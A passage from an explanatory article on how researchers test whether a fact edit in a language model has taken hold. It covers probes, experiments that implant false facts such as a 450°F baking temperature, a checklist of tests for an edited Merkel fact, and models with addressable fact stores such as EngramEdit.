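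In *The Future of Facts*, by contrast, raising reasoning effort from low to medium did not improve generation, but the experiment did not compare reasoning with no reasoning. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models don't by default reason as well as they could when recalling facts, and that reinforcement learning can improve this. A model that fails to recall a fact with reasoning switched on may therefore still store it.

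### What a probe can show

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors, for example to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used one to compare what models encode with what their outputs reveal. They define knowledge relative to a scoring method $S$. For a question $q$, it is the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right one scores higher:

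$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde{a})\in\Omega} \mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde{a})\right]$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of pairs of a right answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde{a}$. If a method ranks "German" above nine of ten other languages, the result is 0.9. The researchers calculated this first with scores from the model's output probabilities and then with scores from a probe.

Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe found 40% more knowledge on average than the outputs showed. The difference was 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. A model's failure to produce an answer, even over that many samples, is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the fact.

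However, when the model never produced the right answer, the researchers had to add it to the list of candidates. The probe then scored vectors from a model that had already been given that answer. This is closer to recognizing a fact than to recalling it, so the result doesn't show that the model had worked out the answer internally but failed to output it.

The main weakness of probes is that they may find information that the model doesn't use. For example, an edit might change the part of Merkel's vector that later layers use, so that it now supports "French", but leave another part that still separates true statements about Merkel from false ones. A probe trained on the whole vector could then recover "German" from the unchanged part, even though that part has no effect on any answer. To check for this, researchers can change the vector along the direction the probe uses and see whether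 the answer changes to match. This check can also mislead, because the intervention may activate a pathway that is normally dormant, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed. Probes can also miss a fact that the model stores, because it may be in another layer or in a format that the probe can't decode.

Two probes can also disagree. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in Llama models, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. One probe, trained on ordinary true and false statements, classified most of the implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. The exceptions were the most implausible implanted facts.

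Slocum and colleagues trained a second probe, on a smaller model, to separate false implanted facts from true statements. They tested it each time on a fact left out of its training. It identified most of the false facts, missing only plausible claims about recent events. The two probes' results are compatible if false facts resemble true ones along one direction in the vectors but differ along another. The second probe responded partly to how normal a statement seemed, so they caution that a probe's ability to detect an implanted fact doesn't mean that the model disbelieves it.

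### Checking one updated fact

If someone has edited a model to give French as Merkel's mother tongue, a reliable way to check the edit is to run all the tests below on both the original and the edited model.

| Test | Example | Evidence against the update |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions, several samples each | "Which language did Angela Merkel speak first?" | "German" |
| Recognition | Ask separately whether her mother tongue is German, French or Spanish | The model accepts German but rejects Spanish |
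| Fact as the first step | "The word for bread in Angela Merkel's mother tongue is" | "Brot" instead of "pain" |
| Fact as the second step | "The mother tongue of Joachim Sauer's wife is" | "German" |
| Indirect use | "Write Angela Merkel a birthday card in her mother tongue" | A card in German |
| Challenge | Ask the model to find errors in a text that says her mother tongue is French | The model corrects it to German |
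| Related facts | Ask for Olaf Scholz's mother tongue and Merkel's birthplace | Either answer has changed |
| Further training | Train on unrelated text, then repeat the other tests | The old answer returns |

Spanish is a control. A model that accepts all three languages may just tend to agree, but one that accepts German and French and rejects Spanish probably still has some trace of the old fact.

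The indirect tasks and challenges follow Slocum and colleagues. To test whether models had learned the cake temperature, they asked them to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also had a second model argue against the new fact over four turns. Passing one test didn't guarantee passing another. Telling the model the false fact in its prompt, for example, worked for indirect tasks but often failed under challenge. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. Fine-tuning on 40,000 generated documents about a fact did best, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge. For instance, one model used a false law of gravity in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

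If the model returns to "German" after reasoning, it may have inferred the answer from other facts, such as Merkel's childhood in East Germany. Slocum and colleagues reduced this problem by implanting a whole background story to fit each false fact. An immediate answer of "German" is better evidence that the old link survived, although a model can make some inferences without writing them down.

With open weights, researchers could also probe the vectors at "Merkel", test whether the probe's direction affects the answer, and switch off the edited MLP's output there. If none of these tests revealed the old fact, they could report that the update held in every format they tried and that they found no trace of German, but they couldn't claim that German was gone from the weights.

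### Models with addressable fact stores

Facts would be easier to check and change if each one were stored in a known place. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* describes a model that looks facts up in a database while it generates text. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) extracted 54.6 million triples from Wikipedia and inserted lookups into the training text. For a sentence about Napoleon's birth, the model learns to write a query with his name and the relation "birth date", and the database returns the date. Training ignores the model's predictions of the returned values, so it does less to make the model memorize them.

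A model with 382 million parameters and a database wrote biographies in which 31.9% of the facts were supported by a trusted source, compared with 14.0% for the same kind of model without a database. The much larger Llama 2 7B reached 34.0%. To make a model forget a group of invented authors, the researchers deleted their database entries. In a test, there was no statistically significant difference between the resulting model and one that had never learned about those authors, and performance on other facts didn't suffer.

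However, the database did not hold the only copy of every fact. With the database switched off, the model completed 38.5% of short factual statements correctly, compared with 58.1% with it on and 52.0% for the ordinary model. It could have guessed some of the answers, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge stays in the weights. Deleting Merkel's entry would remove the copy whose location is known, but might leave another in the weights. The design also covers only facts about entities, and an inexact match can return the wrong entry. The team tested it only on small models.

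Some newer models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, have memory tables inside the network. At each token, the model looks up learned vectors for the n-grams (short sequences of tokens) that end at that token, and uses them in its computation. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) edits facts by changing only these vectors.

At the end of "the mother tongue of Angela Merkel", the model might look up "Merkel", "Angela Merkel" and "of Angela Merkel". Changing only the vector for "of Angela Merkel" would miss questions that begin "Is Angela Merkel". Changing the one for "Merkel" would affect everyone with that surname. EngramEdit therefore generates several wordings of each fact and solves for all the changes together:

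$$\min_U \; \lVert AU-B\rVert^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j \lVert u_j\rVert^2$$

The matrix $A$ records which wordings use which n-grams, $B$ contains the changes that would produce the new answers, and $U$ contains the updates $u_j$ to the n-gram vectors. The penalty $\lambda_j$ is larger for short or common n-grams, which many other prompts use.

After 2,000 edits to LongCat-Flash-Lite, another model with such tables, 99.5% of edits succeeded on the original prompt and 97.0% on reworded ones, where the best competing method reached 67.1%. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 86.8% to 85.2%. When the researchers switched off the updates for one fact, the model favoured the old answer again on average, while switching off the same number of other updates had no such effect. This shows where the edit is stored, but not where the old fact is stored, because switching off an update restores the original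 vector.

The address also depends on the wording rather than the fact. About 2% of the reworded prompts contained none of the n-grams updated for their fact, and these accounted for half of all failures on reworded prompts. On multi-hop questions, EngramEdit was nearly three times as accurate as the best competing method when the model reasoned in writing, but only about as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning when it had to answer directly. Cai and colleagues suggest that the written steps trigger the updated entries. For example, a question about "Joachim Sauer's wife" contains none of the n-grams in Merkel's name, so the model can't look up their entries until it has written "Angela Merkel".
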